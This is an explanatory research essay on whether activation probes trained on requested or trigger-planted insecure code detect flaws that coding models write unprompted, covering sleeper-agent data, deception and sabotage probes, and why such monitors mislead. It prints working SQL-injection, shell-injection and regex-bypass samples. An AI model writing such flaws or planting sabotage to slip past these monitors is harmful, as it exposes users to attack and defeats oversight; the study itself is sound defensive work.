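# Instructed and spontaneous insecurity in training data for code-security probes

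## Insecure code, probes and where the training examples come from

Large language models now write a large share of new software, and some of that code is insecure, meaning it does what the developer wanted but an attacker can also make it do something else. One way to catch such code is to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads or writes the code. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of those numbers and returns a score, here for how likely the code is to contain a flaw.

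A probe needs training examples of both secure and insecure code, and good insecure examples take a lot of work to collect. Researchers therefore often generate them by telling a model to write a flaw, or by training a model to write flaws whenever a certain cue appears in the prompt. In everyday use, a developer makes an ordinary request and the model introduces a flaw nobody asked for. It is far from clear that a probe trained on deliberately produced flaws will detect these.

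### One function, written two ways

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that saves a user's chat message in a database. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used a task of this kind, with a function named `insert_user_message_in_db`, in a post on detecting models with a planted tendency to write vulnerable code. A model might answer in Python by pasting the text into the command:

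```python
def insert_user_message_in_db(db, user_id, text):
    db.execute(f"INSERT INTO messages (author, body) VALUES ({user_id}, '{text}')")
```

Or it might use placeholders:

```python
def insert_user_message_in_db(db, user_id, text):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO messages (author, body) VALUES (?, ?)", (user_id, text))
```

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. Both functions save "hello" correctly, and only a few characters separate them. The pasting version drops the user's text between two quotation marks. An innocent message such as "I can't come" already breaks it, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early. An attacker can close it early on purpose. If user 3 sends the message

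```
hi'), (7, 'I resign
```

then the database receives

```
INSERT INTO messages (author, body) VALUES (3, 'hi'), (7, 'I resign')
```

and saves two messages, one of them in the name of user 7, who wrote nothing.

This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. MITRE's entry, *CWE-89*, defines it as building a command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change the command's meaning. An attacker may be able to use it to read, alter or delete data, or to log in as somebody else. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and cites a wave of attacks in 2008 in which the same string worked against many different programs.

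The placeholder version is safe whatever the user types. Each question mark stands for a value, and the program sends the values separately from the command, so the database never treats the message as an instruction. The hostile message above would be stored in the table as text from user 3. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, lists this method first among its defences.

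### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each usually a few characters long, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

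A probe uses a small part of this. The researcher picks one layer, and then either one token position or a way of combining several. The best layer varies by model. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched for the best layer in each of five models and found that it ranged from layer 7 to layer 21.

Call the resulting vector $x$. A linear probe computes

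$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ is a direction in the space of activations and $b$ is a fixed offset. The score depends only on how far $x$ lies along $w$, so fitting the probe mostly means finding $w$.

The simplest recipe takes the average vector of the insecure examples, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average vector of the secure ones, $\mu^-$:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This is the difference-in-means direction, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) used in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones. They passed the score through the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to get a number between 0 and 1. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, applied the method to vulnerable and repaired code. They also divided $w$ by its length, which rescales the scores without changing their order.

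Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by trial and adjustment instead. Give each training example a label $y_i$, 1 for insecure and 0 for secure, and let $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$ be the probe's estimate. Training then makes the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

This formula penalizes a confident wrong estimate much more heavily than a hesitant one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the same loss to train probes for Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

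Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which another feature varies independently of the label, along a direction that partly overlaps the one of interest. Logistic regression tilts $w$ to reduce the interference, while the difference in means still points along the feature the researcher wanted. In their experiments, the two were about equally accurate as classifiers, but intervening along the difference-in-means directions had more effect on the model's output. Neither method is specific to security; each returns a direction that separates the vectors with label 1 from those with label 0, whatever the reason they differ.

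The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two insecure functions the scores 2.1 and 0.7, and three secure functions the scores 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4. The score of 2.1 is higher than all three secure scores, and 0.7 is higher than two of them, so the probe ranks five of the six possible pairs of insecure and secure functions correctly. Its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, as in the spam-filter example in Google's developer guide *Classification*.

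AUROC measures only ranking, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With the five scores above, a threshold of 0.5 catches both insecure functions and raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 1 raises no false alarms but misses one insecure function. If secure functions vastly outnumber insecure ones, as they may in practice, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is good.

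### Before the code and over the code

The last token of the prompt is the final point before any code exists. In the models at issue, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at this point can carry information about the request and what the model is likely to do next, but not about the code as written. Anthropic applied its probes there and noted that they must rely on precursors of the bad behaviour, since the model had not yet written any vulnerable code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tests whether a model's activations at the same position already predict a vulnerability. If they do, a tool could intervene before the model writes any code.

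A probe at the last prompt token gives every answer to the same prompt an identical score, because the answers all share the same vector at that position. Yan and Yao sampled ten answers to each prompt with the model's randomness switched on, and some prompts produced both safe and vulnerable code. The probe can do no better than chance at telling those safe and vulnerable answers apart. Sternfeld and colleagues largely avoided this problem by switching the randomness off. Three repeated runs of the original prompts then agreed in 322 of 324 cases, and the variation in their data came from small edits to the prompt.

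Reading the code itself means combining many vectors, one per token. Yan and Yao averaged over all the tokens of the answer:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Melo and colleagues used this kind of average for some analyses and the last token alone for others. An average can drown a small flaw. In the pasting version of the message function, the trouble lies in a handful of characters around the quotation marks, and everything else looks like the safe version. Wiryadi compared several ways of combining tokens, and for all five models the search settled on a method that keeps a maximum, over single tokens or over short windows, in preference to the plain average.

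A probe on the model writing the code can pick up information from the prompt, including an instruction to write a flaw, even if it reads only the code tokens. The prompt comes before the code, so every later vector can carry information from it. Wiryadi instead used a second model as a reviewer, which reads a finished function without the request that led to it. This has a practical use because the most widely used coding agents are closed, and a team that deploys one cannot see its activations but can run an open model over its output.

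### Four sources of insecure examples

The pasting version of the message function could enter a training set in four ways. A commit (last row) is a recorded change to a project's code.

| Source | How the flawed function comes about | What supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed insecurity | The prompt asks for the function and for an SQL injection flaw in it | The prompt |
| Triggered insecurity | A model trained to write flaws on a cue finds the cue in its prompt | The trigger |
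| Spontaneous insecurity | A developer asks for the function and the model happens to paste the text in | A security test or a static analyser |
| Human-written code and its repair | A programmer pasted the text in, and somebody later switched to placeholders | The repair commit |

**Instructed insecurity** takes one extra line in the prompt. Yan and Yao wrote two templates that both address the model as a professional Python developer and ask for correct, clean, plausible production code. The eliciting template also asks for a vulnerability of a named type, blended in naturally and not mentioned. Yan and Yao ran CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that examines code without executing it), over the answers to both prompts instead of relying on the prompt to label them. Labelling by prompt would count every answer to the eliciting template as insecure and every answer to the ordinary one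 as secure, but a model can fail to produce the flaw on request and can also produce it unasked.

They requested flaws because the model seldom wrote vulnerable code under the ordinary prompt for two of the five flaw types they studied, code injection and unsafe deserialization. In 5,082 of their 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable code, the safe answer came from the ordinary prompt and the vulnerable answer from the prompt requesting a flaw. But they trained their probes only on the other 4,260 pairs, in which both answers came from the same ordinary prompt, so that the prompt's wording could not reveal the label.

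**Triggered insecurity** comes from sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to behave well unless a trigger is present. In Anthropic's main example, the trigger is the year given in the prompt. A coding question counts as positive if the year is 2024 and negative if it is 2023, so labeling it doesn't require inspecting the resulting code. Anthropic used these labels to score its probes, but derived the probes' directions from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the AI is doing something dangerous.

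With **spontaneous insecurity**, the prompt doesn't show whether the code will be insecure, so somebody has to examine the code. Sternfeld and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark that pairs each programming task with a test of whether the code works and a test of whether it resists a particular attack. For the message function, a security test might send the text about user 7 and check that only one new row appears. Purely static scoring can pass code as secure because it never did what the developer asked, and running the code guards against this. But one of the two labels their probes predict is "functional and secure", so its negative class mixes exploitable code with code that does not work. Static analysis scales more easily but makes errors of its own. Yan and Yao acknowledge that CodeQL misses an unknown number of flaws, and they interpret their vulnerability rates as rates of detectable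 vulnerability.

**Human-written code** involves no prompt. Wiryadi trained on Python functions from SVEN, a collection that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version and includes SQL injection among its flaw types. He tested on real vulnerabilities with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. A CVE number identifies a single disclosed vulnerability, whereas a CWE number identifies a type. Melo and colleagues drew 1,618 pairs of C code from commits that fixed reported vulnerabilities. Pairing holds the author and the project's habits nearly constant, which removes many accidental differences between the classes. However, a repair commit is evidence only that one flaw is gone, so the "secure" version may contain others.

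### Flaws made to order and flaws nobody wanted

Anyone building a monitor needs to know whether a probe trained on instructed or triggered insecurity also detects spontaneous insecurity. If it does, they could save a good deal of money and labour, because deliberately elicited examples are cheap and already labelled, while spontaneous ones have to be identified by tests, analysers or reviewers.

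AI-generated code needs some automatic check because it often contains weaknesses and human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume. Wiryadi cites audits that found at least one weakness in 24 to 29 per cent of AI-generated Python and JavaScript snippets. Static analysers raise many false alarms, even on small programs built to test them. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same monitoring, and their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

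Those probes look for users who want help with cyberattacks, so the malicious request is what the monitor should find. When a coding assistant writes insecure code by mistake on an ordinary task, there is no such request. Probes also perform poorly when their data changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the label's meaning stayed the same. By contrast, moving from requested flaws to unintended ones may change what the probe has to recognise.

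A team could easily miss this. If its probe had learned to recognise requests for vulnerable code, it would still score close to 1 on fresh examples of requested flaws, and the team would have good reason to install it. The probe would then miss the flaw when a developer asked for the message function and got the pasting version, but it would flag a security instructor's request for an injectable function to show a class.

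## Why a probe can learn the instruction instead of the flaw

A request for a vulnerability changes a model's activations, and the vulnerability itself may change them too. If the two always occur together in the training data, a probe can succeed by detecting either one, and it will mostly detect whichever changes the activations more.

### The algebra

Write the activation vector for one coding example as

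$$x = m + a\,u + f\,w + \varepsilon$$

The base vector $m$ is the same for every example. The number $a$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a flaw or contains a trigger, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, $f$ is 1 if the code is insecure, and 0 otherwise. The vector $u$ is the shift that comes with the instruction, and $w$ is the shift that comes with the flaw. (In the earlier formulas $w$ stood for the probe's direction, which is $d$ from here on.) The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that differs between examples, such as the task and the variable names. Its standard deviation is 1 in every direction, so the lengths $|u|$ and $|w|$ are in units of that standard deviation. For a probe at the last prompt token, $w$ is whatever information the activations already contain about a flaw that has yet to appear.

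Suppose a team asks for a flaw in every insecure example and in none of the secure ones. The insecure examples then average $m + u + w$ and the secure ones average $m$, so the difference-in-means direction is

$$d = (m + u + w) - m = u + w$$

To get an AUROC from this, take any two classes whose average activations differ by $\delta$, and draw one example from each. The gap between their scores averages $d \cdot \delta$. Each score carries noise of standard deviation $|d|$, and the variances add, so the gap has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,|d|$. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance that the gap is positive is

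$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,|d|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is a textbook result, and it holds for any fixed direction, including one fitted on different data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked it on activations from language models and found that the measured scores mostly fell on the predicted curve.

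Now put in numbers. Let the instruction cause a large shift, $|u| = 4$, and the flaw a small one, $|w| = 0.5$, with $u$ and $w$ perpendicular. Then $|d| = \sqrt{16 + 0.25} \approx 4.03$. On fresh data of the training kind $\delta$ equals $d$, and

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{4.03}{1.414}\right) = \Phi(2.85) \approx 0.998$$

With spontaneous insecurity neither class contains an instruction, so $\delta = w$. The numerator is $d \cdot w = u \cdot w + w \cdot w = 0 + 0.25$, and

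$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{1.414 \times 4.03}\right) = \Phi(0.044) \approx 0.52$$

A probe pointing along $w$ alone would reach $\Phi(0.5/1.414) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64$ on the same data. That is weak, but no probe could do better with the activations in this example. The probe trained on requested flaws loses nearly all of this ability to detect flaws.

The two shifts need not be perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, then $u \cdot w = 4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. The length of $d$ becomes $\sqrt{16 + 0.25 + 2} \approx 4.27$, and $d \cdot w = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The AUROC on the training kind of data rises slightly, to 0.999. On spontaneous insecurity it is

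$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.25}{1.414 \times 4.27}\right) = \Phi(0.207) \approx 0.58$$

A probe along $u$ alone, fitted with no insecure code, would score 0.57 here, because the instruction pushes activations partly in the direction that insecure code does. The trained probe's 0.58 is therefore little evidence that it learned anything about flaws. If the two directions instead had a cosine of −0.5, the trained probe would score 0.44 and would tend to rank code with spontaneous flaws as safer than secure code.

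Published results give a rough check on the sizes used here, 4 for the instruction and 0.5 for the flaw. Melo and colleagues got an AUROC of at most 0.648 when separating vulnerable from secure C functions, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.54 under the formula. For the instruction, the nearest comparison is from research on social bias. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how far apart activations lie for sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and found separations of roughly 8 to 40 noise units. A request for an SQL injection flaw is at least as explicit as a pronoun, so 4 may well be too low. With $|u| = 8$ and the two shifts still perpendicular, the AUROC on spontaneous flaws drops to 0.51.

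If a probe averages over the code, that is another reason to expect the imbalance, because an instruction can shift the vector at every token that follows it, while a flaw may shift the vector at only a few. In an average over 100 tokens, a shift at all of them keeps its full size, while a shift at five of them shrinks to a twentieth.

### Logistic regression has the same problem

Logistic regression looks for the linear function that best matches the log-odds of the label. In the example above, those log-odds can be worked out exactly. With equal numbers of both classes they are

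$$\tfrac{1}{2}|x - m|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}|x - m - u - w|^2 = (u + w)\cdot(x - m) - \tfrac{1}{2}|u + w|^2$$

The coefficient on $x$ is $u + w$ again. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the difference in means and does just as badly on spontaneous flaws.

Real noise is larger in some directions than in others, and in that case the two methods give different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression approaches the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(u + w)$, which gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot. This adjustment lets logistic regression tilt away from an interfering feature in the case Marks and Tegmark describe, but it requires the feature to vary within a class. Here every insecure example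 has the instruction and no secure example does, so nothing in the covariance distinguishes $u$ as a nuisance.

When there are thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, many directions separate the training data perfectly. As the penalty on large weights goes to zero, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the closest examples. Using both features makes the margin wider. Consider a case with one insecure example at $(1, 1)$ and one secure example at $(-1, -1)$, where the first coordinate measures the flaw and the second measures the instruction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies both correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights the two equally has a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, so logistic regression tends towards the second probe.

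Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even if a concept's own features classify every training example correctly, a maximum-margin probe will also use a correlated feature, provided that feature separates the examples nearest the boundary. A stronger security signal would therefore raise the probe's score on spontaneous flaws, but it would not be enough to make the probe ignore the instruction, so the false alarms on requests would remain.

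### Four cells and three detectors

There are four kinds of example, because an instruction to write a flaw can be present or absent and the code can be insecure or secure. The table shows how three idealised probes would score each kind: one that detects the instruction, one that detects insecure code, and one that detects the model's intention to write a flaw.

| Example | Instruction detector | Insecurity detector | Intention detector |
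|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction present, code insecure | High | High | High |
| Instruction present, code secure | High | Low | High if the model tried and failed, low if it ignored the request |
| Instruction absent, code insecure | Low | High | Low if the flaw is careless, high if it is sabotage |
| Instruction absent, code secure | Low | Low | Low |

A team that labels code by its prompt trains on the top and bottom rows, where the three columns are identical, so its data fits all three detectors equally well. Testing on held-out examples from the same two rows can't show which detector the probe is, even if the probe's direction came from somewhere else, as Anthropic's did.

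The middle rows show that, in the perpendicular case, the probe from the algebra is for practical purposes an instruction detector. With the alarm threshold midway between the two training averages, it separates requested flaws from ordinary secure code well, flagging 98 per cent of the former and 2 per cent of the latter. But it also flags 97 per cent of the secure functions that a model wrote despite being asked for a flaw, and it catches under 3 per cent of spontaneous flaws.

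*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found almost the same pattern in a real model, with a probe meant to tell test prompts from everyday ones. Test prompts usually come in a rigid format such as multiple choice, and everyday prompts don't. The probe was trained on rigid test prompts and free-form everyday prompts, and it classed 98.8 per cent of the test prompts and none of the everyday prompts as tests. Devbunova then used another model to rewrite everyday prompts in the rigid format, and the probe classed 94.5 per cent of those as tests. It classed none of the conversational test prompts as tests.

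Training on all four cells cut false alarms on rewritten everyday prompts to 7.2 per cent and raised detection of conversational tests to 100 per cent. The second figure calls for some caution because the conversational tests all came from one dialogue dataset, which the new probe may partly have learned to recognise. The first probe still clearly failed, although it had looked nearly perfect on its training set.

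More examples from the same two cells would not have fixed the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built difference-in-means directions for the same test-versus-everyday distinction, using 36 combinations of wording around identical task texts. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while the average cosine across different wordings was 0.37. By analogy, a team that reuses one template to request flaws in ten thousand coding tasks will measure $u$ for that template very precisely. Varying the template should average out some of the effects specific to each wording, but the direction will still include whatever all requests for a flaw have in common.

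### Relabelling the code with an analyser

The natural fix is to pool all the code and label it with a static analyser, as Yan and Yao did. The middle rows of the table then contain secure code written despite a request for flaws, and flawed code written without such a request.

This helps, but the instruction usually remains more common among the insecure examples. If a share $p$ of the insecure examples and a share $q$ of the secure ones had the instruction, the difference in means is

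$$d = (p - q)\,u + w$$

Relabelling shrinks the contribution of $u$, and removes it only when $p = q$.

Yan and Yao's pairs supply realistic values. None of the safe answers came from the prompt that requested a flaw, so $q = 0$, but 5,082 of the 9,342 vulnerable ones did, so $p \approx 0.54$. Had they trained on the whole collection instead of leaving those 5,082 pairs out, and had $u$ and $w$ been perpendicular with the sizes used above, the instruction would have contributed $0.54 \times 4 \approx 2.18$ to the direction and the flaw 0.5. The AUROC on spontaneous flaws would be

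$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25}{1.414 \times \sqrt{2.18^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.079) \approx 0.53$$

which is barely better than the 0.52 from the fully confounded data.

Adjusting for the covariance helps more here because the instruction now varies among the insecure examples, which raises the average within-class variance along $u$ from 1 to about 2.98. Dividing by that variance cuts the instruction's contribution from 2.18 to 0.73. This raises the AUROC from 0.52 to about 0.58, which is about half of the possible improvement to 0.64. Logistic regression should give a similar AUROC.

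An analyser's mistakes can bring the confound back in another form. For instance, Yan and Yao's eliciting prompt asked the model to blend the flaw in. If the analyser misses these requested flaws more often than careless ones, insecure code written under the instruction will be labelled secure and will fill the cell meant for secure code written despite a request for a flaw. If the model complies every time, that cell has no genuine examples, whatever tool supplies the labels.

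### The case for an intention detector

A defender of instructed data can argue that the request matters only because it leads the model to represent the flaw as something it is about to write on purpose. The probe would then detect that representation, which would also appear if the model sabotaged code with no request in the prompt. A probe that detected this would be very useful.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Their training examples put the same factual statement after a prompt to be honest or deceptive, and leave out the last few tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive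 intent rather than content.

The figures are evidence against the probe having learned the content of the response. They are much weaker evidence against it having learned the instruction, because the response text was identical in both classes and only the prompt differed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that scores were equally high whether a model told to lie had lied or answered correctly. Kumar leans towards thinking that the probe detects the prompt, but does not rule out that it detects intention, and suggests that such probes could still be useful for monitoring intent.

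The algebra shows how much hangs on the difference. Split the instruction's shift into two perpendicular parts, $u = r + v$, where $r$ comes from the text of the request and $v$ from the intention it produces. Keep $|u| = 4$ and make the parts equally long, about 2.83 each. Unrequested sabotage then shifts the activations by $v + w$, and the trained probe separates it from ordinary secure code with an AUROC of

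$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{8 + 0.25}{1.414 \times 4.03}\right) = \Phi(1.447) \approx 0.93$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the text of the request accounts for the rest, the figure is 0.59. Training on two cells gives the same $u$ in both cases, so the team cannot tell which kind of probe it has.

None of this changes the result for careless flaws, which involve neither a request nor an intention. The AUROC for them stays at 0.52. So a probe could be good at detecting vulnerabilities that a model plants deliberately, and still miss the pasting version of the message function when the model had only reproduced a common bad habit. Whether that is a failure depends on what the team wanted to catch, though a team that calls its probe an insecure-code detector presumably wanted to catch both kinds of flaw.

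### What control tasks can show

Researchers who study probes have long worried that a high score is weak evidence of what a probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags carry no grammatical information, so the probe can only memorise each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

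A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3 per cent accurate on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, the neural network's score is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network could do almost as well by memorising.

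*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference fails with instructed insecurity. If the examples in the algebra are given random labels, a control probe scores about 0.5 on fresh data, while the real probe scores 0.998. The real probe's selectivity is about as high as it can be, but the probe is detecting the instruction, which is present in the activations and can be learned without memorising anything. Random labels can reveal that a probe is too powerful, but not that the original labels are confounded.

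A control has to target the suspected confound. Noël adapted the idea to difference-in-means directions by randomly flipping the sign of each contrast, which removes the contrast's meaning but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting directions reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the scores from an earlier study of test awareness. Noël also trained a classifier on word counts alone, without a language model, and it separated the test prompts from the everyday ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The same check takes a few minutes to run on the prompts for a set of instructed flaws, and if one template requests every flaw, the AUROC will be 1.

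*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that fits the security case closely. Its probes predict whether transplanting a given activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position.

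The equivalent for code is to shuffle the security labels separately among examples with the instruction and examples without it. When the data comes from only two cells, every label in the first group is 1 and every label in the second is 0, so the shuffle changes nothing. The control probe trains on the same data as the real one and reaches the same 0.998, so selectivity is zero.

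## Insecure code written on request: how the datasets are made and what else differs

The algebra used one vector $u$ for everything that comes with a request for a flaw. But a request also changes the code a model writes in ways unrelated to whether an attacker can exploit it. Those changes remain in the code after a researcher deletes the request, and they depend on how the dataset was made.

### CyberNative's pairs

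CyberNative, a publisher on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a synthetic dataset of vulnerable code snippets paired with corrected versions. Each row also describes the vulnerability. The format suits direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, with the corrected snippet as the preferred answer and the vulnerable one as the rejected answer. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) used more than 400 of these pairs for each of Python, C++ and Java to build a direction for code security.

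In one of the Python pairs, a function lists the files in a folder that the user names. The vulnerable version runs `os.system("ls " + user_input)`, which passes the whole string to the operating system's shell. A user who types `photos; rm notes.txt` lists the `photos` folder and also deletes `notes.txt`. The corrected version calls `subprocess.run` with the list `["ls", user_input]`, so the user's text arrives as a single argument and the semicolon has no effect. The correction also imports a different module, captures the output and prints it. A probe could use any of these additional changes to tell the two versions apart, though none of them is needed to distinguish safe code from unsafe code.

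Another Hugging Face user, AetherPrior, added the CWE numbers later in *CWE-Code_Vulnerability_Security_DPO* by giving OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the description and vulnerable snippet from each row and asking for the most likely number. The question presented the snippet as an example of the described flaw, which made the model less likely to report that the flaw was missing. The labels therefore reflect the description more reliably than the code's behavior.

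### AVIATOR's injected flaws

Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *AVIATOR*, start with a working C or C++ function and the type of flaw they want in it. Their system has 13 agents, made up of nine language models, each with a narrow task, and four conventional tools.

The first agent summarises what the function does, where untrusted input enters and where the code performs sensitive operations. A tool then loads a description of the requested flaw from a catalogue of 133 CWE types. Another agent lists whatever keeps that flaw out of the function, such as a check on the length of an input. The injector rewrites the code using all this information and four similar pairs of safe and vulnerable functions retrieved as examples. Lbath and colleagues also fine-tuned the injector on 3,789 pairs of real functions. A fifth agent tidies the formatting, completes code that breaks off too early and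 removes edits that only affect comments.

The rest of the system checks the result. A tool compares the new function with the original, and if only comments or whitespace differ, an agent tries the injection again. If the code itself changed, one agent corrects the edit where it misses the requested flaw, and a second reviews it after another comparison. Cppcheck, a static analyser, then examines the code. A verifier reads its warnings together with the edits and decides whether the flaw is there. If it isn't, another agent tries once to repair the injection before the process returns to the injector. The system allows at most ten correction attempts.

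Lbath and colleagues checked small programs for the requested flaw using ESBMC, a tool that searches systematically for executions in which a program fails. The flaw was present in 95 per cent of attempts on SARD100, a set of compact test programs, and in 91 per cent on FormAI, whose programs are more complex. ESBMC could not handle functions taken out of large real projects, so three of the researchers inspected 100 of those by hand. They reached a verdict on 97 and found a weakness in 90.

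They also tried a single prompt that asked one model to analyse the function, inject the flaw and check its own work. This succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts on SARD100 but only 31 per cent on FormAI. The full set of agents, without fine-tuning, reached 85 per cent on FormAI. A team that simply asks a model for a flaw and labels the answer insecure may therefore mislabel most of its positive examples, at least if the code is complicated and the model is comparable to the 32-billion-parameter one used here.

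### The emergent-misalignment set

Betley and colleagues (2025) made a widely reused set of insecure code for *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper about models that start behaving badly on many topics after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. The set derives from the coding data for Anthropic's sleeper agents. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which derives steering directions from models fine-tuned on the set, describes 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that does the task insecurely. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the users don't ask for a flaw and the answers contain no warnings. A companion set gives secure answers to the same requests.

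*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces an item in which the user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and supplies an unfinished template. The answer is meant to limit the script to the company's own addresses, which it does with this pattern:

```
https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com
```

An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so `https://notmycompany.com` passes, and an attacker can register that domain. The pattern also has no end anchor, so `https://alerts.mycompany.com.attacker.net` passes too. A reviewer could easily miss these flaws, and no comment or variable name draws attention to them.

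An example like this looks like spontaneous insecurity because an ordinary request is followed by flawed code. However, the flaws are deliberate, and the model being probed did not write them. The set is also easy to turn into triggered insecurity. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) combined 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 secure ones and put a trigger phrase only in the prompts of the insecure ones.

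### Differences in the code

The most obvious leak is text in the code that marks it as insecure. A model asked for an injectable version of the message function might put `# vulnerable: input not escaped` above the query or name a variable `unsafe_query`. Lbath and colleagues repeatedly got over-commented edits from their early prototypes, which is partly why AVIATOR has an agent for tidying up. Dubiński and colleagues guarded against the same problem when they told models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discard any wrong answer that came with a disclaimer or a hint that it was wrong on purpose.

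Requested flaws may also be cruder than accidental ones. The `os.system` snippet could come from an introductory security course, and a probe could classify many such examples correctly just by learning that `os.system` is bad and `subprocess` is good. That rule wouldn't help it detect the address pattern above. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors trained on synthetic examples learned superficial cues of this sort. They also measured the variety of code in several datasets by the entropy of its spread in a space of code embeddings. FormAI, with 310,486 AI-written programs, scored 3.61, while a test set of 24,781 real functions scored 5.09. The FormAI result concerns model-written code in general, not only code with requested flaws, but it suggests that generating more model-written code is a poor way to get variety.

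The mix of flaw types also differs. Whoever writes the requests chooses the mix, and some requests then fail more often than others. AVIATOR succeeded in one of only four attempts at flaws that expose confidential information. When Lbath and colleagues replaced that broad category with a more specific flaw, three of the four worked. Every group with at least five examples had a success rate of 80 per cent or more, so verification would distort the mix only moderately here. A single prompt with a much lower success rate could distort it far more. If the secure examples come from different tasks, a probe can also use the topic. It would classify database code as insecure, for example, because most of the requests were for SQL injection.

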